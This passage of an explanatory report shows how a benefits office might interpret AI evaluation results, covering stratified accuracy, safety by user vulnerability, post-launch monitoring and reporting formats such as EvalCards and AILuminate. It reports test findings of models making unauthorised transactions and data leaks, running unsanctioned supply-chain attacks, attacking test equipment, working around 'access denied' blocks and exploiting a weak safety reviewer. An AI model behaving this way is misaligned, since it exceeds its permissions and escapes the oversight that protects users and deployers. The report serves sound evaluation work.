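| Medium | About 5 | About 5 for finance, 4 for health |
| High | About 5 | About 3 |

On the researchers' scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. If 60% of a benefits office's claimants resembled the study's high-vulnerability clients, 30% the medium ones and 10% the low ones, the office's average safety rating for health advice would be about 3.5. Benefit claimants often have the problems that defined high vulnerability in the study, so a rating for a generic user is especially likely to mislead a benefits office.

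Users might prevent some of this harm by explaining their situation. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another used those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same and worked about equally well. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the rating from a judge who hadn't seen the profile. Real users may disclose less than they say they would, as many participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study did.

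The study's main weakness is its judge, o3. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, and o3 may lower its rating when it reads about debt and illness, whether or not the advice is worse for that person. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because it appeared with all three models and in both fields. The study used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme and tested single questions instead of conversations.

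### Bare models and products with safeguards

A product usually adds safeguards to the model inside it, such as detectors, limits on what the model can do and staff who monitor its use. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without these safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. Its results for office tasks show how much difference one safeguard can make, in this case the instructions to ask for approval that users get by default. The tests used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes, so the mistake rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

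| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no instructions | Sol, with instructions | Astra, no instructions | Astra, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The provider's instructions more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. An organisation that writes its own instructions should check that it hasn't dropped the provider's, particularly if it uses Sol, the older model.

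The type of failure also matters. With the instructions in place, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall failure rate of 5.7%, nearly twice Astra's 3.0%. But its rate of data leaks was 4.6%, almost the same as Astra's 4.5%, and most of its disadvantage came from unauthorised messages. If the benefits office's assistant can read case files but can't send anything without a caseworker, the overall figures would exaggerate the benefit of choosing Astra.

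Several layers of defense may also protect less than their separate results suggest. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model and a detector blocks 90% of attacks in general. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks will succeed. But attacks that get past the model may also be harder to detect. If the detector blocks only half of them, 5% of all attacks will succeed. Attackers look for attacks that get past both layers, so a deployer needs a result for the whole product.

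Results for a model tested without its safeguards can also be alarming. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its release with its cyber classifiers, which detect hacking, switched off. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

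A deployer can infer that the model's training alone doesn't reliably keep it within bounds, and that an agent with internet access needs other barriers. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) draw much the same conclusion in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The 29% figure doesn't predict how many of a deployer's own tasks would end this way, because the simulated tasks were difficult hacking exercises, not office work. It also isn't an estimate for the product on sale, whose classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, though the test didn't measure how much. The researchers also suspect that Astra sometimes behaved this way because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

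The ranking of the two models doesn't carry over either. In one of OpenAI's own tests, also without safeguards, models worked on very hard hacking exercises while a second, easier prize was available in the surrounding test equipment, which they were supposed to leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra did worse than Sol in the other test, which also concerned hacking outside the permitted area, so a deployer can't conclude from either test that one model generally respects limits better.

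Some results obtained without safeguards concern what an attacker could do with a model, so they matter even to an office that never buys it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median cost per run was $168. But the network had no human defenders and no cloud services, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review their risk assessments, but warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

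Safety results also go out of date when the provider updates the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the two newer models' refusal boundaries after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A deployer whose software switches automatically to the latest version can't assume that the older version's jailbreak results still apply, or that the new version will refuse the same requests.

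### Severity as well as frequency

A failure rate counts every failure equally. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol looked for a way round an obstacle such as an "access denied" message in 64% of runs, mostly in low-stakes situations. In another, it exploited gaps in a badly configured safety reviewer in 0.3% of runs. The second behaviour could still be more serious for an organisation that relies on such a reviewer to stop dangerous commands.

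The benefits office can weigh frequency against severity without assigning an exact value to every harm. Suppose that in 10,000 requests X wrongly refuses 200 claimants, while Y wrongly refuses only 40 but twice reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. A safety score that counts every error equally would be 98.0% for X and 99.6% for Y. If each wrongful refusal takes up 15 minutes of staff time, choosing Y over X saves the office 40 hours but causes two disclosures. Y is therefore the better choice only if one disclosure does less harm than losing 20 hours of staff time, which no office would accept.

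The office probably wouldn't learn about the disclosures from a published test. At a rate of two in 10,000, Y would have an 82% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without one. Even then, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 disclosures in 10,000 requests. For the most severe harms, the office should look at the number of relevant tests and the highest rate consistent with their results, because a reported rate of zero may only mean that the test was small.

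## Which local checks add most to published results?

Checking a few dozen of its own cases helps a deployer most where the published evidence is thin and the cases are common enough to affect its decision. In the benefits office, those are the multi-step cases, which make up only 5% of the test but 20% of the office's requests. X and Y also differ more on them than on any other kind of case.

### Combining a published result with a local test

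X solved 20 of the 50 multi-step cases in the published test, or 40%. Suppose the office runs X on 30 of its own multi-step cases, picked at random, and caseworkers find 18 of the answers correct, or 60%. If the office uses only its own 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 75%. Pooling all 80 cases gives 47.5%, but this treats a test item as just as informative as a real request, although the office's prompts, tools and paperwork may differ from the test's.

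A compromise is to discount the test items. If the office counts the 50 items as 20 local cases at the same 40% accuracy, they contribute 8 correct answers:

(8 + 18) / (20 + 30) = 52%

In general, if the published accuracy is a, the test items count as n₀ local cases, and k of m checked cases are correct, then

estimate = (n₀ × a + k) / (n₀ + m)

The 95% interval for the 52% runs from about 38% to 66%. Statisticians call this kind of discount a power prior. It works like partial pooling, with the published result in place of the group average.

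| The 50 test items count as | X's accuracy on multi-step cases | X's expected accuracy in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 local cases | 60% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 78.5% |
| 20 | 52% | 77.9% |
| 50 | 47.5% | 77.0% |

The office can base the discount on how far it thinks X's local accuracy may be from its accuracy in the test. If u is the standard deviation of that difference, n test items count as

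n₀ = 1 / [1/n + u² / (a × (1 − a))]

Counting the 50 published items as 20 local cases corresponds to a u of about 8.5 points. If the office's files are much messier than the test's and staff set u at 15 points, the 50 items count as about 9 cases and the estimate rises to 55%. A bigger test helps little because its items still come from outside the office. With u at 8.5 points, a million published items would count as only about 33 local cases.

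The office should settle the discount before it sees its own results, or someone who favours X could pick the discount that makes X look best. Once it has the results, it should also check that the two are compatible. With u at 8.5 points, a 20-point difference is unremarkable. If X had solved 27 of the 30 local cases, the difference would be 50 points, far more than the office had allowed for, and averaging the two results would make little sense. Staff would need to find out whether someone had picked easy cases or marked them too generously. If neither had happened, they would need to rely on the local result.

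With the 52%, Y's lead in the office narrows from 6.7 to 4.3 points, but only if Y still gets 70% of multi-step cases right there. If the office's cases are easier than the test's, Y probably does better on them too, so it's worth running both assistants on the same 30 cases. Suppose X gets 18 right and Y gets 23. If they disagree on only five cases, all favouring Y, the standard error of Y's lead on these 30 cases is about 7 points. If they disagree on 13, with nine favouring Y and four favouring X, it is about 12 points.

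### Where to spend a limited number of checks

The office had good reason to use all 30 checks on multi-step cases. The table compares other ways of using them on X, with each test item counted as 0.4 of a local case.

| Where the 30 checks go | Standard error of X's expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| No checks | 2.9 points |
| A: simple, English | 2.9 |
| B: forms | 2.9 |
| C: other languages | 2.7 |
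| D: multi-step | 2.4 |
| A random sample of all requests | 2.6 |

If the office already has the equivalent of n local cases in a stratum with local share q, one more check lowers the squared standard error by about

q² × a × (1 − a) / n²

The first check in D is worth more than four times as much as one in C and about 300 times as much as one in A. After about 23 checks in D, another check there is worth no more than one in C, and the office should divide the remaining checks between C and D.

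This calculation probably gives too much weight to the published results for simple questions. Counting the 600 items in A as 240 local cases makes sense only if X's local accuracy is typically within about a point of the published 95%. If staff think it could easily be 5 points away, the 600 items count as about 18 local cases, and checks in A become more useful than checks in C. So the office should also check strata where it has a specific reason to expect trouble, such as a new web form.

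A check is also useful only if its result could change the decision. If only the results for D changed, X would have to go from 30 points behind Y to 3.5 points ahead before the office should choose X. If only the results for A changed, X's lead there would have to grow from 7 points to more than 29. Neither change is likely, but the published results rule out the change in A much more firmly. Which checks are useful also depends on what the office is deciding. If it has already decided to leave multi-step cases to caseworkers, it doesn't need to check D. If it is thinking of letting the assistant answer forms without review, it should check B.

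Gans considers the simpler rule of testing next wherever the user is least sure of the system's reliability. This suits someone who wants to eliminate blind spots. But it leaves out how often each kind of task comes up, so an office that followed it might use its checks on a type of letter that arrives twice a year.

### When selective reliance pays

Selective reliance means using a system only on tasks where it is reliable enough. In Gans's bridge example, someone who can accept an average span of 6 metres loses by crossing without seeing the spans, because the span length averaged over every metre walked is 6.8 metres. If each metre walked is worth 1 minus one-sixth of the span's length in metres, this person loses an average of 0.13 per metre. Someone who can see the spans uses only the 2-metre ones and gains 0.13.

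The same happens in his full model, where a user who can see the local error relies on the system only when that error is below their tolerance. If a user's tolerance is half the average error, using the system for everything loses an average of 1 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1. According to his formulas, the same user, if able to see the error, uses the system for about 35% of tasks and gains an average of 0.18 per task. When tolerance is twice the average error, using the system for everything already gains 0.5 per task, and seeing the error adds only about 0.05.

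Suppose a correct answer saves the benefits office 4 minutes of staff time and a wrong one adds 15. The table shows the average minutes saved per request at the published accuracies.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A: simple, English | 3.05 | 1.72 |
| B: forms | 2.10 | 1.34 |
| C: other languages | −1.70 | 0.58 |
| D: multi-step | −7.40 | −1.70 |
| All requests | −0.66 | 0.62 |
| Only the strata where it saves time | 1.34 | 0.96 |

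If the office sends every request to one assistant, Y saves time and X wastes it. If the office can send only suitable requests, X becomes the better choice because it is very good at the simple work and no longer handles the rest. Over 10,000 requests, X would then save about 220 hours, compared with 160 for Y. An assistant with lower expected accuracy can therefore be more useful to an office that knows where that assistant is weak.

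These figures exclude sorting time. If a caseworker needs a minute to sort each request, X's saving falls to 0.34 minutes per request, and the office does better to use Y for everything without sorting. Sorting mistakes also reduce the saving. If a quarter of the multi-step cases are mistaken for simple questions and sent to X, its saving falls from 1.34 to 0.97 minutes per request, before subtracting sorting time.

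A user who sees the local error does at least as well as a blind user under any pattern of errors, since they can always make the same choices as the blind user. The claim that there is always something to gain depends on the model, in which every system gets some tasks exactly right. A real system may be too unreliable for an office's purposes on every kind of request. The figures of 0.18 and 35% also depend on Brownian motion and randomly placed knowledge points. Gans assumes a free and perfect signal of reliability, and notes that the gains shrink towards zero as the signal gets noisier. The assistant's own confidence may be a poor signal, since most agents in the Princeton tests couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong.

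### When a check is worth its cost

A caseworker who reads an answer before it goes out can prevent some of the losses. The check pays if

time per check < error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Suppose a check takes 1.5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. It saves an average of 0.6 minutes on X's answers to simple questions and 1.2 on forms, less than the check takes, so it isn't worth doing for either. On answers in other languages it saves 3.6 minutes, which turns an average loss of 1.7 minutes from using X into a gain of 0.4. On multi-step cases it saves 7.2 minutes, but using X still loses 1.7 minutes per case, so caseworkers should handle these without X. An office that also counts harm to claimants would check more.

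Gans derives a similar three-way rule for paying extra for a "reasoning" mode, in which the system spends more computing time on an answer. He treats reasoning as a second, imperfect piece of evidence about the correct answer. If the original error is v and the second piece of evidence has error e, combining them leaves

v × e / (v + e)

With a tolerance of 1, an e of 2 and a cost of 0.1 per task, the user should take the quick answer when v is below 0.5, use reasoning when v is between 0.5 and about 1.6, and not use the system when v is higher. If reasoning is accurate enough, there is no value of v at which the user should avoid the system. The exact cutoffs assume that the two errors are independent. If the system repeats its original mistake while reasoning, or a caseworker finds the same wrong answer convincing, the formula overstates the check's value.

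### Learning where a system works

Users usually have to discover the weak areas by trying the system and checking the results. Gans models a user who believes that similar tasks have similar reliability, so each check also tells them something about nearby tasks. If this user always tests the task they are least sure about, their greatest remaining uncertainty after t checks is at most

4 × (noise in each check) × γ(t) / (t − t₀)

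Uncertainty and noise are both measured as variances, and t₀ is the number of checks needed to reduce the uncertainty to the noise in a single check. γ(t) is the most a deployer could learn about the system's reliability from t checks, and it grows faster when tasks vary in more ways. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, and ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the limit on uncertainty takes about 2.5 times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension and 20 times as many if they vary along ten. An office with a few standard forms might learn quickly where X works, but an office that writes open-ended letters could take far longer.

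The formula gives an upper limit on how much uncertainty remains, although Gans calls it a speed limit on learning. A careful tester will learn at least this fast and might learn faster. Many users will learn more slowly than the formula implies because it is impractical for them to try the system on the tasks they are least sure about.

Users who give the system only tasks they consider safe get no new evidence about how it does on others. Gans shows that an improvement far enough from anything they have tried is worth nothing to them until they try something new. Suppose a new version of X gets 85% of multi-step cases right. Using it would then save 1.15 minutes per multi-step case, or about 38 hours over 10,000 requests of all kinds, but an office that stopped sending X these cases a year ago wouldn't find out. It can check by having X draft answers to 20 randomly chosen multi-step cases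 after each update and comparing them with the caseworkers' replies, without sending the drafts to anyone.

This result assumes that users learn nothing about tasks too different from those they have tried. The trap is weaker if they can learn something about such tasks, or if the provider publishes convincing results for them. Gans also assumes that an update never makes the system worse at anything, but real updates sometimes do, so the office should recheck its "safe" strata as well.

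### Predicting missing scores

Some researchers try to fill gaps in published results without running new tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model largely determine its scores across all the benchmarks. On sets of benchmarks where the same models all had scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models.

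The BenchPress method converts each score to log-odds, then finds the two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark that best reproduce the known scores. It uses those numbers to calculate the missing scores.

| What BenchPress predicts | Median error |
|---|---|
| Scores the researchers had hidden | 4.6 points |
| The rest of a model's scores, from five selected benchmarks | 3.93 |
| The same, from five cheaper benchmarks | 4.55 |
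| Scores of 27 newly released models, from five known scores each | 4.83 |

Half of the errors are larger than these medians, so BenchPress's predictions couldn't have separated X from Y, which are 1.7 points apart. BenchPress does better at ranking, preserving 92.1% of the pairwise rankings of models on the same benchmark when differences of up to five points count as ties. It also gives a 90% interval for each prediction, which helps a buyer decide whether to pay for a missing score. The public scores come from different harnesses and settings, and changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than 5 points.

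A model's score on a task can be estimated from a description of the task alone, without any test scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) described the tests behind 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, leaving out the tests' names and all results. GPT-5 predicted the scores from these descriptions with an average error of about 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average every time. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points.

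An error of 15 points is far too large for choosing an assistant. But GPT-5 was much better than chance at predicting which of two parts of the same dataset a model would score lower on, especially when the true scores were far apart. An office with no stratified report could use such a ranking to decide which requests to check first. The evidence covers only two older models, though, and the office's description would have to mention whatever makes its cases difficult.

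Both methods predict the score that an evaluator would publish. Even a perfect prediction would give the benefits office just another average over someone else's mix of tasks, measured on someone else's harness and without the office's own caseworkers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves point out that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, which a predicted total can't.

### Monitoring after launch

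*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a NIST report, summarises three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs steadily, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. The report collects experts' views about what is difficult and doesn't test any methods.

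Several of those difficulties apply to the benefits office. Caseworkers have to work out the right answers to live requests themselves, often late and at some cost. Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how large a change should trigger action. The office can use its checked cases from before launch as the baseline, but it needs to know how poorly a small monthly sample detects changes.

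Suppose the office chooses Y and uses it for everything, with an accuracy of 82%. Each month it checks 50 random answers and investigates if 35 or fewer are right. If accuracy stayed at 82%, the office would get a false alarm in about 3% of months. If accuracy fell to 72%, it would have about a 43% chance of noticing in any given month and about an 81% chance of noticing within three months. It could catch the drop sooner by checking more answers, which takes more work, or by raising the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

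Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to monitor and whether to do it on a schedule or after particular events. Doing both is useful here because a monthly sample can reveal gradual, unexpected changes, and extra checks after a model update or a change to the web form can reveal a sudden fault before the next sample is due.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method organisations can use to plan their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation works in four stages from its objectives to a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. The method could help an office plan its checks around a decision, but there is no evidence yet that assessments planned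 this way better predict results in use.

### What user reports can and can't show

Random samples are poor at finding problems that nobody thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a formal system for collecting reports from individuals, looking for patterns across them and acting on the findings. Social media exposed this problem because it affected many people and made for entertaining posts. Posts about a fault that affects a few claimants with unusual housing costs probably wouldn't spread that way.

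A deployer can run such a system without owning the product. One hospital system collects clinicians' notes on mistakes by an AI tool that writes up appointments, and the edits they make to its text. If it found, for instance, that the tool often makes errors with medicines taken on a schedule, it could warn clinicians and tell the supplier. Reading the reports together also shows who a problem affects. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the US vaccine reporting system indicated that the raised risk was limited to younger men.

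The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because

reports = cases × error rate × share of errors that people report

Suppose the office handles 3,000 simple questions in English and 3,000 requests in other languages, and Y gets 12% and 18% of them wrong, respectively. That is 360 errors in English and 540 in other languages. If English speakers report 10% of the errors and other claimants report 2%, the office receives 36 reports about English answers and about 11 about the rest. English then looks like the bigger problem. Claimants who don't know that an answer is wrong won't report it, and a workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected only unhappy users to respond to pop-up surveys.

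Dai and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with unequal reporting. An analyst can assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, or collect other information about those rates, for example by verifying some of the reports. Verification can show whether reported errors are real, but finding errors that nobody reported takes a random sample. If several claimants complain that Y gets appeal deadlines wrong, the office can treat appeals as a separate stratum, draw 30 at random whether or not anyone complained about them, and check Y's answers to estimate how often it gets the deadlines wrong.

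## Which reporting formats help people decide without full information?

A provider could present the 1,000 test results for X and Y in at least six ways. The formats differ in what readers can do with the report and in how much they must know about their own work to use it.

| Format | What readers must know | What they can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Nothing | Compare systems on the same test | They take the test mix for their own |
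| Grade | Nothing | Rule out clearly poor systems | Large differences vanish within a grade |
| Table by stratum | Rough shares | Reweight the results or work out bounds | They have to do the sums, and some rows rest on few items |
| Adjustable calculator | A guess at each share | See how much the choice depends on the guess | The answer looks more precise than the guess |
| Ready-made local profiles | Which profile is closest | Read off an estimate | No profile fits, or the provider picked flattering ones |
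| Conditional statements | One or two shares | Settle a choice or rule out a system | The limits are loose |

A reader can produce the other five formats from the table by stratum, but can't recover the table from a score or a grade. A calculator contains the same information as the table, because a reader who enters 100% for multi-step cases gets back X's 40% for those cases. Gans wants providers to report performance by task category so that organisations can do their own reweighting.

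The calculator makes it easier than the table does to try different mixes of requests. If someone in the office starts from the test mix and replaces simple questions with multi-step cases, X's lead disappears once multi-step cases pass about 9.6% of requests. The office then needs to know only whether its share of multi-step cases is above or below 10%.

### X and Y as profiles and as conditional statements

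Someone who knows many benefits offices writes ready-made profiles of a few typical ones, and the provider calculates the results for each profile. The four profiles here are invented.

| Profile | A: simple | B: forms | C: other languages | D: multi-step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly simple questions | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| Mostly forms | 30% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
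| Many languages | 40% | 20% | 35% | 5% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Many languages and complex cases | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 75.5% | 82.2% |

An office that falls between two profiles can average them. Halfway between the top and bottom rows, X would get 83.0% and Y 84.4%. These figures are exact because expected accuracy is a weighted sum of the shares. Choosing the wrong profile causes a larger error for a system whose accuracy varies more between request types. If an office picks "many languages" but 10% of its requests are multi-step cases, with correspondingly fewer simple questions, the table overstates X's accuracy by 2.75 points and Y's by 0.9.

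The choice of profiles also matters, because X's provider could publish only the top two rows and every figure would still be correct. An association of benefits offices would have less reason to leave out the other two.

Conditional statements need even less local knowledge. They come from the same bounds that let the office compare the assistants with only rough shares.

| If, in your office, | then |
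|---|---|
| at least 20% of requests are multi-step cases | expect at most 84.0% from X and 84.4% from Y, with Y ahead |
| at least 37% are in other languages | Y is ahead |
| other languages and multi-step cases together make up at most 11% | X is ahead |
| other languages and multi-step cases together make up at most 20% | X gets at least 80% right |
| multi-step cases make up at most 16% | Y gets at least 80% right |

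Each statement holds however the remaining requests divide, which makes it safe but imprecise. An office with the mix in the bottom row of the profile table would learn from the top statement that it should choose Y and that X gets at most 84% right, although the reweighted estimate for X is 75.5%.

The thresholds also have margins of error. Y's 30-point lead on multi-step cases comes from 50 items for each assistant and has a standard error of about 9.5 points if the two assistants' errors are independent. If the lead were one standard error smaller, Y would be sure to win only when at least about 25% of cases were multi-step. If it were one standard error larger, about 15% would be enough. A careful provider would therefore print "at least a quarter" instead of "at least a fifth".

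### From model cards to EvalCards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would describe the model's intended uses and report performance separately for different groups of people and conditions, so the original model card was already a stratified report. FactSheets, proposed the same year, describe a whole AI service, which can combine several models. A service is closer than a single model to what a benefits office buys.

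The Model Facts label (2020), by Sendak and colleagues, is a one-page summary for clinicians, based on medicine labels. Their example was a sepsis model at Duke University's hospitals. The label combines performance figures with directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model, which a nurse can act on without understanding performance measures such as AUROC.

Older formats such as model cards don't suit language models well. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found that model cards don't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a metric and a way of prompting. Model cards also have no dedicated place for safety tests. An EvalCard is a compact table with rows for the languages and types of input tested, the ability and safety results, and any outside assessments.

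Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. The developers of OLMo 2 had reported safety as a single average, 80.6, over six datasets, so readers could not see separate results for toxicity, bias and false statements. The release blog for a small Qwen3 model claimed training in 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones had been tested. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed the languages the model was "trained to work on", also without showing whether anyone had measured its performance in them. An office with many requests in Zulu needs the list of tested languages, because training in a language does not show how well the model handles it.

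### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate project with a similar name. Its cards are web pages filled in automatically from existing sources, because developers have seldom adopted forms they must complete by hand.

To decide what the cards should contain, the researchers screened 748 papers, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 recommendations. They grouped the recommendations by stage, from designing a test to maintaining it after publication. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff recruited through their own networks (10 interviews according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text).

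The website combines descriptions of benchmarks, a shared database of test results, and catalogues of models. A language model drafts the descriptions from papers and data repositories. The website gives every score a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, the path shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by the company Artificial Analysis. The level for parts of a benchmark could hold the four strata of the benefits test if someone had published them.

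Each card shows four signals.

| Signal | What it tells a reader | How the website works it out | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether someone else could run the test again | Looks for settings such as the randomness and maximum length of answers | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | Whether there is enough documentation to interpret the score | Counts how many of 28 fields have an entry | Measures the paperwork, not the quality of the test |
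| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Separates developers from outside evaluators | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or organisations agree | Flags differences above 5% | Ignores sampling error |

The last weakness matters for small strata. If two evaluators each drew 50 new multi-step cases, and X's true accuracy on such cases was 40%, their results would probably differ by more than five percentage points.

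Readers can see the signals in two modes, which draw on the same records. Research mode lists the missing settings and shows how set-ups differed. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other non-technical readers. It replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also briefly notes what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for.

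Reuel and colleagues then used the website to survey public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The survey covered 101,843 results according to the abstract and 101,955 according to the main text. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing for 95.6% and the randomness setting for 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, none of the groups included the evaluation plan or its limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and outside evaluators had tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers had recorded none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators had recorded an average of 16.6%.

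The median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of the documentation fields, the equivalent of three out of 28. This figure probably understates how well evaluators document their benchmarks, because a benchmark's designers may have published a thorough paper that nobody has yet added to the website's source. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description there. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the rest. The median therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the website has descriptions for.

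Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Among the 181 groups with results from several organisations, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.

Some of these disagreements may be matching errors. In a manual check, the website's software identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. Llama 3.2 also comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. A flagged difference is a good reason for a deployer to read both sources, but it doesn't prove that either is wrong.

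Reuel and colleagues give no grades and don't judge whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. They worry that developers will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test. An office could use the cards to check who tested X and under what settings, but it would still have to find results for multi-step cases and combine them with its own shares.

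### How AILuminate turns safety results into grades

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, was designed to give a single overall grade that would help non-technical people make decisions such as whether to buy a system. Contractors wrote prompts for 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and unqualified advice. A group of AI evaluators marks whether each of a system's answers breaks the rules, and the score is the percentage that do.

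Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system. For the reference, MLCommons uses the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two such models will therefore always earn a Good or better.

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
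| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

Suppose the reference violates the rules in 1% of its answers. A system at 0.6% and one at 1.4% would both be graded Good, although the second fails more than twice as often. If better small models later bring the reference down to 0.4%, an unchanged system at 1% will drop from Good to Fair. MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, warns that a good grade means that risk is low relative to the reference, not that there is no risk.

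The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness in one hazard. Suppose all 12 hazards have the same number of prompts and the reference scores 1% on each. A system that scores 0.8% on eleven hazards and 5% on privacy would score 1.15% overall. Its overall grade would be Good, but its privacy grade would be Poor. MLCommons also publishes grades by hazard, and an office that handles claimants' files should look at the privacy grade before the overall grade.

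Errors by the AI evaluators blur the grades further. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless answers. The benchmark's designers argue that the same bias affects the reference, which substantially reduces the effect on grades, but the bias doesn't cancel completely. Suppose the evaluators catch every violation but also flag 1% of harmless answers. A system with a true violation rate of 3% would appear to have about 4%, and a reference with a true rate of 1% would appear to have about 2%. The system would get a Fair because its rate looked twice as high as the reference's, when it was actually three times as high and deserved a Poor. The technical paper acknowledges that the margin of error around a result can span several grades, but a buyer who sees only the word "Good" can't know this.

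The grade also covers a narrower range of problems than its name suggests. For legal and financial advice, the test checks for statements without a disclaimer, so X could state a wrong entitlement and still pass by adding one. Each test is a single prompt, and the prompts and marking rules follow American English and US norms. The prompts represent ordinary users with harmful or vulnerable intentions, not skilled attackers. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program to rewrite prompts, which raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

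MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for such attacks. When it tested 39 systems, three earned Very Good for ordinary safety, but none scored above Good under attack. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so a buyer can learn only that the ordinary safety grade doesn't show how well a system resists attacks.

Software around a model can change its grade. In the public results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each got a Fair on their own and a Good with a filter on their output. A deployer who sees only the Good for Mistral Large and installs it without the filter is using a system that got a Fair.

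MLCommons (2026) has since announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate, with backers including KPMG, Google and Microsoft. The programme is meant to connect general standards with measured performance, but the announcement only commits MLCommons to building it and doesn't show that it works.

Some grades apply to companies instead of products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes how seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from risk assessment to governance. Such a grade may help an office decide which suppliers to trust, but it can't show which of two assistants will leak fewer addresses, especially if the same company makes both.

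### Do these formats improve decisions?

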